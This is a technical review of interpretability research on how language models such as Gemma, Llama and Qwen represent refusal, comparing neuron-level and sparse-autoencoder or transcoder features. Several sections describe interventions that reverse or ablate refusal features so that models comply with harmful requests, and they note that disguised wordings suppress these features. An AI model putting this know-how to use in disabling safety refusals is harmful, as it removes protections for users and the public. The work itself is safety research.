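The expression 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Joad and colleagues measured activity at the last token before the response, when the model has processed the whole request.

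The two sets differ in both topic and response, so a feature for harmful topics can score as highly as one for refusal. A related result of theirs, on directions in Gemma 2 9B, suggests that this matters. Two directions that both start from answered harmless prompts, one leading to refused harmful prompts and the other to refused harmless prompts, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10. If both mainly captured refusal, they should have been much more similar.

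The selected features do influence refusal, however. Joad and colleagues averaged the decoder vectors of the ten highest-scoring features for each of their 11 categories of refusal and added the result to the residual stream. They chose test prompts of which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 71 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 65 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, depending on the category. Random features had a much weaker effect. Because the experiment combined the ten vectors, it does not show which of them mattered.

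Joad and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of 11 categories of refusal to find out what the categories have in common. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists, or about 5 per cent of the 16,384 in the dictionary. They conclude that refusals share a core set of features, while other features are specific to particular styles or subjects.

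The size of this core is doubtful. At layer 20, the lists for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous shared 849 features, even though the refusal directions for these categories were almost orthogonal (cosine −0.06). Part of the overlap may come from the harmless prompts, since 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool. The length of the lists may also contribute. Few features are active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may have had a positive score. Features tied at zero would then fill the remaining places, possibly in the same order on every list.

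The top ten features are more informative. Those that recurred across settings responded to requests for harmful or illicit content, disinformation, impossible knowledge and personal details about the model itself. Others appeared in only one category, such as a harassment feature in hate speech and an audio transcription feature in requests beyond the model's abilities. But these descriptions are unreliable, because GPT-4 wrote them from the 20 prompts in each dataset that activated the feature most. It labelled feature 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on prompts about the model's abilities. Either the feature is polysemantic or the label partly describes the dataset.

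### Decoder direction and gradient attribution

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) combined two rules about a feature's output. They studied the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only the residual-stream SAEs from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

The first rule scores a feature by how closely its decoder vector aligns with the refusal direction r:

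cos(d_j, r) = (d_j · r) / (‖d_j‖ ‖r‖)

Yeo and colleagues kept the ten closest features at each layer, which gives 260 candidates in Gemma's 26 layers and 320 in Llama's 32. A high score means the feature pushes the residual stream towards refusal when it is active. It doesn't show that the feature is active on harmful requests, or that later layers use its output.

The second rule addresses this by estimating each candidate's effect on the first word of the response. Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", so Yeo and colleagues defined

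m = P(first token of a compliant response) − P("I")

Ordinary activation patching from a matching harmless prompt would be slow to run for every feature, and the two prompts would need to have similar lengths. Yeo and colleagues instead took the replacement value from a second run on the same prompt with the refusal direction removed, and approximated the effect on m with gradients:

effect of j ≈ (f_j′ − f_j) · (1/N) Σ_k ∂m/∂f_j

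Here f_j is the feature's original activation, f_j′ is its replacement, and the sum averages the gradient over N = 10 points between the two. The researchers averaged this estimate over the prompt's tokens and kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

This procedure uses the refusal direction twice, first to choose the candidates and then to produce the comparison run. It therefore favours features that act through that direction. Features that act through other directions that control refusal could easily be missing from the candidates. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the direction.

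To test the selected features, Yeo and colleagues reversed the sign of their activations and used a classifier to judge the responses to 300 harmful requests from three benchmarks. With the two-step rule, the intervention was effective at turning refusals into compliance in both models. Selecting features only by their closeness to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma, where they suspect that this method favoured features near the layer from which the direction came. Gradient attribution alone performed poorly. In Gemma, it often selected features for creativity or programming syntax, because many features unrelated to refusal can affect the choice between two opening words.

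The researchers also tried selecting the features whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma, intervening on these features lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62 to 23 per cent, while intervening on the features chosen by the two-step rule lowered it only to 60 per cent. A large difference in activation evidently does not guarantee that a feature is specific to harmful requests.

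In the main experiment, Yeo and colleagues chose a separate set of features for each prompt and tested it on that same prompt. The result shows that a given refusal depends on a few features, but not whether one fixed list accounts for refusals in general, which they examined in a second experiment.

### Features upstream of refusal

In the second experiment, Yeo and colleagues found a set of features for each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every set. Intervening on these common features affected refusal more than intervening on the category-specific ones, even within the category that the specific features came from. Yeo and colleagues therefore call the common features refusal features and the rest harm features.

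They then tested whether the harm features influence the refusal features:

| Model | Intervention | Fall in refusal features' activation | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm features | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random features | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm features | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random features | 19% | 0.04 |

Yeo and colleagues made the random set 100 times as large as the set of harm features. This was sensible because most randomly chosen features are inactive on a given prompt, and changing the sign of a zero activation has no effect.

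The positions where these features are active also suggest that the model detects harmful content as it reads, then combines this information into a decision before it responds. Harm features tend to be active on the relevant words. For example, a feature for risky behaviour is active on the word "overdosing". Refusal features are most active on the formatting tokens between the request and the response.

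The division between harm and refusal features is less clear than the names suggest, because it depends on whether a feature is in all seven sets rather than on what it represents. One of Llama's refusal features has the automatic description "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", which would also fit a harm feature. The two groups also had similar average cosine similarity to the refusal direction, 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. This is partly due to the selection, because a harm feature whose decoder was far from the refusal direction could not become a candidate. The model may have many such features further upstream.

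The two stages, detecting harmful content and refusing, complicate any comparison with safety neurons. If a neuron search found units for detection and a feature search found units for refusal, they would have found different parts of the same mechanism.

### Features that a prompt suppresses

Yeo and colleagues also compared harmful requests in disguised wording with plain versions that the models refused. When a model complied with the disguised request, the refusal features were less active than on the plain version, by 73 per cent in Gemma and 40 per cent in Llama. When the model refused both versions, the differences were only 18 and 10 per cent. A feature can therefore be important to safety but only slightly active on the prompts where safety fails.

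Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish two reasons a feature may have low activity. The input may not drive the feature, or it may drive the feature while other active features reduce its activity. They call features in the second case suppressed. A rule based only on which features are active on a prompt cannot distinguish the two cases.

Their method uses transcoders. When the dot product of one feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector is negative, the first feature suppresses the second. For feature j with encoder vector e_j, Swain and Dutta define the drive and the suppression on a prompt as

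α_j = e_j · x̄

γ_j = Σ_s |d_s · e_j| f̄_s

where x̄ is the residual stream averaged over the prompt's tokens, f̄_s is the average activation of feature s, and the sum covers the active features that suppress j. They average both quantities over refused prompts and convert them to standard scores, z_α and z_γ, which measure how far a feature lies from the mean. The final score, counterfactual activation potential (CAP), is

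CAP_j = z_α · z_γ · SC_j

The last term, safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers ablate the feature, counting only prompts on which it is active.

Ablating every feature would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first used activation statistics to choose 50 candidates in each of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the candidates changed at least one refusal into compliance, which is a weak criterion. The most influential feature in each model changed between 54 and 83 per cent of the refusals tested.

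The best evidence for suppression comes from amplifying the features that suppress a candidate while leaving the prompt unchanged. Raising them to eight times their normal activation lowered the candidate's activation by 42 per cent on average and turned 29 per cent of refusals into compliance. Amplifying random active features in the same layers by the same factor lowered it by 6 per cent and changed 5 per cent of refusals. Restoring a candidate's activation on a prompt that the model had answered rarely brought the refusal back. Swain and Dutta infer that refusal depends on several features together. Ablating one feature at a time may also underestimate the importance of features that have a backup.

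Selecting features by decoder direction can miss features that contribute to refusal. Among ten of the highest-CAP features in Qwen3 8B, those with higher CAP scores tended to have decoders pointing further away from the refusal direction (rank correlation −0.82). A rule like Yeo and colleagues' first step would have discarded many of these features, though ablating them reduced refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the candidates' decoders pointed slightly towards refusal on average.

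Swain and Dutta also show that differences in activity don't reliably indicate causal importance. One Gemma 2 2B feature ranked 41st of the 50 candidates by how well its activation separated refused from harmless prompts, yet ablating it changed 79 per cent of refusals. Another was active on 69 per cent of refused prompts and 41 per cent of harmless ones, with almost the same strength on both. They cite it as an example of the general-purpose features that a firing-rate rule wrongly selects. But it later had the highest safety criticality of any candidate in that model, at 0.81. A feature can therefore be active on many harmless prompts and still be important to refusal.

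CAP has two limitations. It only considers features that are active on at least ten refused prompts, so it cannot find a safety feature that other features always suppress. And because standard scores can be negative, a feature that is below average on both drive and suppression gets a positive product, just like one that is high on both. A high CAP score is therefore not enough to show that a feature is strongly suppressed.

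### Polite wording and the first token

A feature can be active during refusals because it reflects their wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined this possibility in Qwen3 1.7B. The refusals were responses to factual questions the model could not answer, and they typically began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei did not test whether these refusals use the same direction as safety refusals, so the results are only suggestive for safety.

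Kazei trained a probe to distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then used an SAE to decompose the probe's direction. Three rankings helped identify the relevant features: how strongly the direction activated each feature when passed through the encoder, how closely each decoder vector aligned with the direction, and how much each feature's activation differed between refusals and wrong answers. The top features concerned the style of the response, including hedging about the present moment, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the opening word "As".

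Only the "As" feature was in the top eight of all three rankings. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49 per cent of wrong answers. When Kazei added its decoder vector to the residual stream on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first token became a refusal opening every time. The apology feature was active on 97 per cent of refusals, yet the refusals contained no apologies, and adding its decoder vector did not make the model begin with an apology. Ranking features by how often they fire on refusals would have scored the two almost equally, even though their effects were very different.

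The "As" feature also had a smaller effect on full responses than on the first token. Only about a third of the full responses became refusals, while the others began with "As of" and went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced about the same proportion of refusals. The feature apparently controls how the response begins, and the text that follows determines whether it becomes a refusal. Methods such as gradient attribution that measure an effect on the first token may therefore overstate a feature's effect on refusal, which is a reason to judge complete responses, as Yeo and colleagues did.

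The SAE in Kazei's study was trained on the pretrained base model, but the refusals came from the instruction-trained version. A feature that arose during instruction training might be missing from the SAE's dictionary or appear as a combination of several older features for polite language. The SAE also explained only half of the variance in the activations, so it may have missed many features. It is therefore unclear whether the instruction-trained model itself separates refusal into these styles or whether the split results from using the base model's dictionary.

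Yeo and colleagues also used SAEs trained on base models, but they checked how much this mattered. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with its reconstruction by the original SAEs. This rose to 0.98 after they trained the SAEs further on chat data, so the original SAEs had captured most of the direction but missed a meaningful part of it.

### Whether the features are specific to safety

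If a feature serves only refusal, strengthening it should make a model more cautious without affecting its other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2025) tested this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They examined features that were active while the model refused to give instructions for making a weapon, and found that five affected refusal and others did not.

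O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying features that mediate refusal made a model more resistant to attempts to elicit harmful responses, in single prompts and in longer conversations. But it also lowered performance on several general benchmarks, including safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. They suggest that refusal features may be more closely tied to the model's general abilities than researchers had assumed.

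A polysemantic feature might contribute to refusal on harmful prompts and to something else on mathematics problems, so amplifying it could disrupt both. But amplification can also do damage without this overlap. Holding a refusal feature at a high value on a mathematics problem gives the model a strong signal that would normally be absent, and later layers may respond badly even if the feature has no role in mathematics.

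Yeo and colleagues' results show why the type of intervention matters. When they reversed the activations of the selected features, mathematics accuracy fell only from 62 to 60 per cent in Gemma and did not fall in Llama. Reversal leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it does little on problems that don't activate the refusal features. To make the models refuse harmless requests, the researchers had to set the activations directly, because multiplying values at or near zero had almost no effect.

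The two studies used different models and dictionaries, so they do not settle whether refusal features are specific to safety. Phi-3 Mini's loss of performance shows that amplifying these features has side effects, but not that the model normally uses them for other tasks. Researchers could investigate this by measuring how often the features are active on the benchmark questions without steering, and how much performance falls when unrelated features are amplified by the same amount.

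## Whether neurons and features match in weights and activations

The most direct way to compare safety neurons with safety features is to pair each feature with the neuron most like it and measure how similar they are. Researchers have done this for features in general, but not for features selected for their role in refusal. Their results seem to conflict, since one study found almost no resemblance and another found that many features are near copies of neurons. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured and where in the model they measured it.

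### Two measures of similarity

A feature and a neuron have a weight match if their encoder similarity and decoder similarity both exceed a cutoff. Encoder similarity is the cosine similarity between the directions they read, and decoder similarity is the cosine similarity between the directions they write.

The usual cutoff for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which Paulo and Belrose (2025) also used to compare SAEs with each other in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This is far above chance, since two random directions in the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in absolute value. But two vectors at the cutoff are still far from identical. The angle between them is 46 degrees, and the neuron's direction accounts for only about half (0.7² = 0.49) of the squared length of the feature's vector.

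Researchers compare a neuron's activations with a feature's in two ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together across tokens. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well the neuron detects the feature. It is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature is active than on a random token where the feature is inactive, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

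These two measures can differ widely. Suppose that a neuron is active on 1.2 per cent of tokens and a feature on 0.1 per cent, and that the neuron is always active when the feature is. If both are either on or off, their correlation is only 0.29, but the AUC is 0.99. The correlation is low because the feature is absent on most tokens where the neuron is active, while the AUC is high because the neuron is off on nearly all tokens without the feature. AUC therefore favours polysemantic neurons, which may respond to the feature's concept and to many others.

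A neuron and a feature can also write nearly the same vector to the residual stream but do so on mostly different tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 301 pairs of features and neurons from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. All had a decoder similarity of at least 0.8, but their encoder similarities ranged from 0.3 to 1. Among pairs with an encoder similarity below 0.5, the neuron was a poor detector for the feature, with a median AUC of about 0.61. The median was 0.66 for encoder similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.98 between 0.7 and 0.85. This possible mismatch matters for refusal because Yeo and colleagues chose their candidate features by decoder direction alone.

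### A feature that needs two neurons

Activations can also depend on neurons that would not be identified by matching weights. Suppose a layer's output has only two dimensions, and two neurons each have an activation of 1. One writes (0.6, 0.8) and the other (0.6, −0.8). An SAE feature reads and writes along (1, 0) and is active only when its input exceeds a threshold of 1.0.

The cosine similarity between the feature and each neuron's write vector is 0.6, below the 0.7 cutoff. Together, however, the neurons write

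(0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0)

which drives the feature to 1.2. Removing either neuron leaves an input of 0.6, and the feature falls silent. A one-to-one comparison would report a feature with no counterpart and two unrelated neurons, even though the feature depends completely on both.

Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 doesn't solve the problem, because a one-to-one rule would then pair the feature with one neuron and leave the other unmatched, although both are equally necessary. To find the match, one has to compare the feature with the neurons' combined output, which points exactly along (1, 0). This comparison requires knowing that the neurons are active together, which one can't learn from their weights.

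The problem gets worse as features combine more neurons. If a feature's direction is an equal mixture of k orthogonal neurons, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√k. This is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore rules out any equal mixture of three or more orthogonal neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SAE features are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons". If so, one-to-one matching would find almost no matches.

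### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated encoder and decoder similarities for the features of 13 public transcoders, which other researchers had trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most of these transcoders, neuron features formed a tight cluster separate from all the other features. Each neuron feature closely matched a single neuron in both its encoder and decoder weights. In practice, Shabalin and Piotrowski identify neuron features by their weights alone.

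The table gives results for seven of the transcoders with a cutoff of 0.7, averaged separately over the first and second halves of each model's layers.

| Model | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
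| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a small share of most dictionaries, but they fire on average more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a large share of the features active on a given token. In the second half of the layers, they account for more than half of all activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share depends on the layer and the cutoff. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma models, with a cutoff of 0.6, it rises from 58 per cent of activations in the 1B model to 83 per cent in the 27B model.

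Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger Gemma models because these transcoders all have about 262,000 features, while larger models have more neurons to copy. If the dictionary contained exactly one feature for each sign of each neuron, neuron features would make up 5.3, 7.8, 11.7 and 16.4 per cent of it in the four models, which is close to the measured shares. The trend therefore does not show that larger models have cleaner neurons.

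Most neurons have a matching feature if the dictionary is large enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The share of neurons whose write vector matched some feature's decoder rose from 78 per cent with 32,000 features to 93 per cent with 256,000, and was no higher with a million. This criterion is weaker than the definition of a neuron feature because it ignores the encoder.

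A neuron and a feature can match closely without being interchangeable. In the same layer, neuron features fired about a third as often as their neurons, so each covered only some of the contexts in which its neuron was active. When a neuron feature was the most active feature on a token, its neuron typically ranked only 12th in the layer, and when it was the 32nd most active, its neuron typically ranked around 250th. A search limited to the 64 most active neurons would therefore miss many neurons whose features were active.

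### Agreement with the MLP's own computation

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output, and it could do so without computing the output in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this with the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. On a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features:

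J = Σ_j d_j e_jᵀ

Here d_j and e_j are feature j's decoder and encoder vectors. The MLP's Jacobian is a similar sum over neurons. The researchers compared the two matrices by treating each as one long vector and taking the cosine similarity.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. If those other features were accurate combinations of several neurons, they should have contributed more, because the MLP's Jacobian contains those neurons' terms too. The result suggests that these features help reproduce the layer's output without computing it the way the layer does.

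However, this evidence has two weaknesses. First, a score of 0.3 is low, so even the neuron features reproduce the layer's response only loosely. In late layers, keeping the same number of the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did. Second, the Jacobian describes small changes, while ablating a feature is usually a large one, so a feature that contributes little to the Jacobian could still have a strong effect when removed.

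Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the original MLPs. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the output. The corrected neurons had a higher reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence, meaning that the altered model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

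This comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such training for the transcoders. Without the correction, the selected neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B. The experiment shows that a few dozen neurons per layer retain most of the information needed for the model's predictions, but not that transcoders would still do worse after similar training.

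### Which features reappear with another random seed

If a feature corresponds to something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should contain it too. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They matched features between the SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder were both matched to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and 30 per cent in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B.

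Features with clear labels did not always reappear in other runs. One feature without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

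In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 to study features that fail to reappear across runs. They used only the decoders to estimate how often each feature returned. Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to offset their lower activity.

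Yet the unstable features were more than noise, because their decoders occupied a smaller part of the space than those of stable features, and largely the same part in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same region of activation space along different axes. Two searches could therefore select features that have no close individual matches but together cover the same directions. As in the two-neuron example, comparing whole sets would reveal agreement that comparing individual pairs would miss.

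Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested which transcoder features are stable, meaning that they reappear in a second training run. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 78 per cent of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, roughly the number of neurons in the layer counting each sign separately. A little under half of the features that reappeared were neuron features. At both sizes, more than 90 per cent of neuron features were stable.

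Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of the features a transcoder reliably learns are neuron features. But their results with another type of transcoder, JumpReLU, do not support this. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, 67,000 were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the stable features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these unmatched features. They deserve attention because the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which supply much of the evidence for neuron features, also use JumpReLU.

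Training choices also affect weight matches. In the TopK transcoders, many features that matched no neuron had hardly moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the encoders along neurons' reading directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss. A transcoder can evidently describe the same layer about equally well with very different numbers of neuron-like encoders, so a missing weight match may reflect how the transcoder was initialised more than how the model works.

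### Features that combine several neurons

A case study on the word "red" shows that something like the two-neuron example happens in a real model. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none responds only to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders contains features whose strongest activations are all on the token "red".

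The decoders of two of these features are approximately mixtures of four neurons. For one feature, the decoder's cosine similarity is 0.58 with the closest neuron and 0.78 with the mixture. That mixture consists mainly of the "red" and "transparent" neuron and the colour neuron, each of which narrows the meaning of the other. One-to-one matching would classify this feature as unrelated to any neuron, although a few neurons account for most of its direction. By contrast, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder represented the same prompt with neuron features that were often as ambiguous as their neurons.

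A test on 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", provides broader counter-evidence. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the single unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76 per cent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

No single neuron detects the same phrases as one feature, but a small set of neurons can do so together. A classifier that used eight neurons from one layer detected the phrases about as well as one that used a single transcoder feature, with an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Specific types of harmful request could work the same way, since many depend on a combination of words that are harmless separately.

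Another experiment shows how little one can infer from a missing weight match. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same design and number of neurons explained 98 per cent of the variance in the output, but reproduced only 73 per cent of the original neurons in its weights. A copy with a quarter as many neurons reproduced 6 per cent. For some of the missing neurons, several neurons in the smaller network together had a similar effect on the output. For example, the smaller network had no close copy of a neuron that responded to opening brackets in asides, but its neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in the same direction when the original neuron did.

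### Line position, addition and distress

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at behaviours that other researchers had explained with either neurons or features. In text with lines of fixed width, some features in Gemma 3 4B are most active at a particular distance from the start of the line. Of the eight clearest examples in layer 20, seven each followed the activity of a single neuron across the line. Most of these also matched their neuron in weights, but one matched only in activity.

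Addition allows a more demanding test because the relevant neurons are known. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy from 94 to 24 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same criterion to select 87 transcoder features, and removing those lowered accuracy to 31 per cent. The two sets have similar effects, although there are about three times as many features as neurons.

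Of the 87 features, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the neurons. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75 per cent, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 caused. The 24 evidently matter a great deal once the others are gone, perhaps as a backup. If the researchers had kept only the features with a close weight match, they would have missed most of the effect.

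In the example closest to safety, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied distress, their term for responses that express strong negative emotion. They gave the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. They used these conversations to derive a distress direction in the residual stream, much as Arditi and colleagues derived the refusal direction. They traced which neurons in later layers responded to this direction, then had another language model pick out those that seemed related to emotion. This left 41 neurons, including one that promotes "apology" and its variants and another that promotes "guilt" and "mistake".

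When the researchers multiplied these neurons' write vectors by −4, the average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10. The share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66 to 31 per cent, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change. A small set of neurons can thus influence an emotional behaviour in a chat model. But the edit reversed and amplified the neurons' output instead of removing it, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no comparison with transcoder features here, so the experiment does not show that the two methods would agree.

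### Why Claude 3 Sonnet's features looked so different

The strongest evidence against a correspondence between neurons and features comes from Templeton and colleagues. They took a random sample of features from their million-feature SAE, trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and correlated each with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found "almost no resemblance" in meaning between each feature and its neuron.

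This result conflicts less with the evidence for neuron features than it first appears to, because the two papers emphasise different measures. Templeton and colleagues counted features, and by that count Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that most features match no neuron. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, about 93 per cent of features did not meet their definition of a neuron feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise the large shares of activations that come from neuron features, a measure that gives more weight to features that fire often. Templeton and colleagues did not report what share of activations came from the 18 per cent of features with a higher correlation.

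The location of the dictionary also matters. A feature in the residual stream can combine the output of attention and many MLPs, so there is less reason for it to resemble one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features were less prominent even when they moved from transcoders to SAEs on the output of a single MLP. With a looser cutoff of 0.5, neuron features made up 4.4 per cent of the SAE's dictionary and 19 per cent of its activations. But 83 per cent of them still reappeared when the seed changed, compared with 1.2 per cent of the other features.

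Depth could also explain part of the difference. Neuron features become common only about halfway through Gemma 3 4B, and Templeton and colleagues examined only neurons in the first half of Claude 3 Sonnet. They also used Pearson correlation, which can be below 0.3 even when a neuron is active every time the feature is. None of these explanations alone accounts for the lack of resemblance in meaning, but a polysemantic neuron could look unrelated to a feature that covers only a small part of its activity. A direct test would apply both teams' measures to the same dictionary.

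Another study shows that the choice of location is not the whole explanation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons with transcoder features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. For 66 per cent of features, no neuron had a decoder similarity of 0.3 or more. Only 3.2 per cent had a match above 0.9. In manual checks, pairs with higher similarity more often shared a meaning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or produced features absent from the original layer.

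Their figure probably overstates the mismatch. They looked for the highest cosine similarity, not the largest absolute value, but a gated neuron can add or subtract its write vector, so a feature that perfectly copies a neuron's negative side would have a similarity of −1 with that neuron and could count as unmatched. They also counted features without weighting them by activity. Many of the unmatched features would probably still be unmatched if both signs were allowed, since Shabalin and Piotrowski, who did allow both, also found that most features in a dictionary match no single neuron.

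### Limits for refusal

Except in the distress experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied base models, which have had no instruction training and so have not learned to refuse as chat assistants do. The researchers tested no refusal features, and they measured activity mainly on English web text, where harmful requests are rare.

Most of the evidence also concerns dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and transcoders that each approximate a single layer. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. In a preliminary test on one such model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 16 per cent of transcoder features were neuron features, but they covered only about a quarter of the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and found that features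 resembled neurons less as they wrote more to later layers.

Existing work on refusal makes the comparison even harder, because Yeo et al. and Joad et al. studied SAE features in the residual stream. The transcoder features that Swain and Dutta selected are better candidates, because one could compare their encoders and decoders with neurons in the same layer. Chen et al. found safety neurons in Llama 2 mostly in deep layers, where neuron features tend to be common, but the features that control refusal there could still be ones that combine several neurons.

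## Whether neurons and features play the same causal role

Several neurons could together have the same causal effect as a feature, even if none of them matches a feature on its own. Researchers test this by keeping or removing whole sets of neurons or features and comparing the effects on the model's behaviour. The studies that do this with both neurons and features cover grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. For refusal, the case for a shared mechanism relies on an indirect argument about the refusal direction.

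### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m measure a behaviour, such as the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. Write m(M) for its average value in the full model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(C̄) for its value when C itself is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when everything is ablated. Arora and colleagues use the standard definitions:

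faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.6 and removing only the circuit gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Faithfulness and completeness each reveal a fault that the other misses. If a model has two groups of neurons that can each produce a refusal alone, keeping only one group gives a faithfulness of 1, the best value. But ablating that group leaves the other as a backup, so completeness is also 1, which is its worst value. If refusal instead needs both groups, ablating either one gives the best completeness, 0, but keeping only one gives the worst faithfulness, also 0.

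It follows that two perfect circuits made of the same kind of unit must overlap. If they did not, keeping only one would ablate the other, which is enough to eliminate the behaviour. This reasoning does not apply to a circuit of neurons and a circuit of features, because keeping a set of features does not ablate any particular neuron. Equal scores therefore show that both methods can find an adequate circuit, but not that they found the same one.

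### Subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with SAE features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb to continue sentences built from four templates. For example, "The athlete that the managers" calls for "like". They ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

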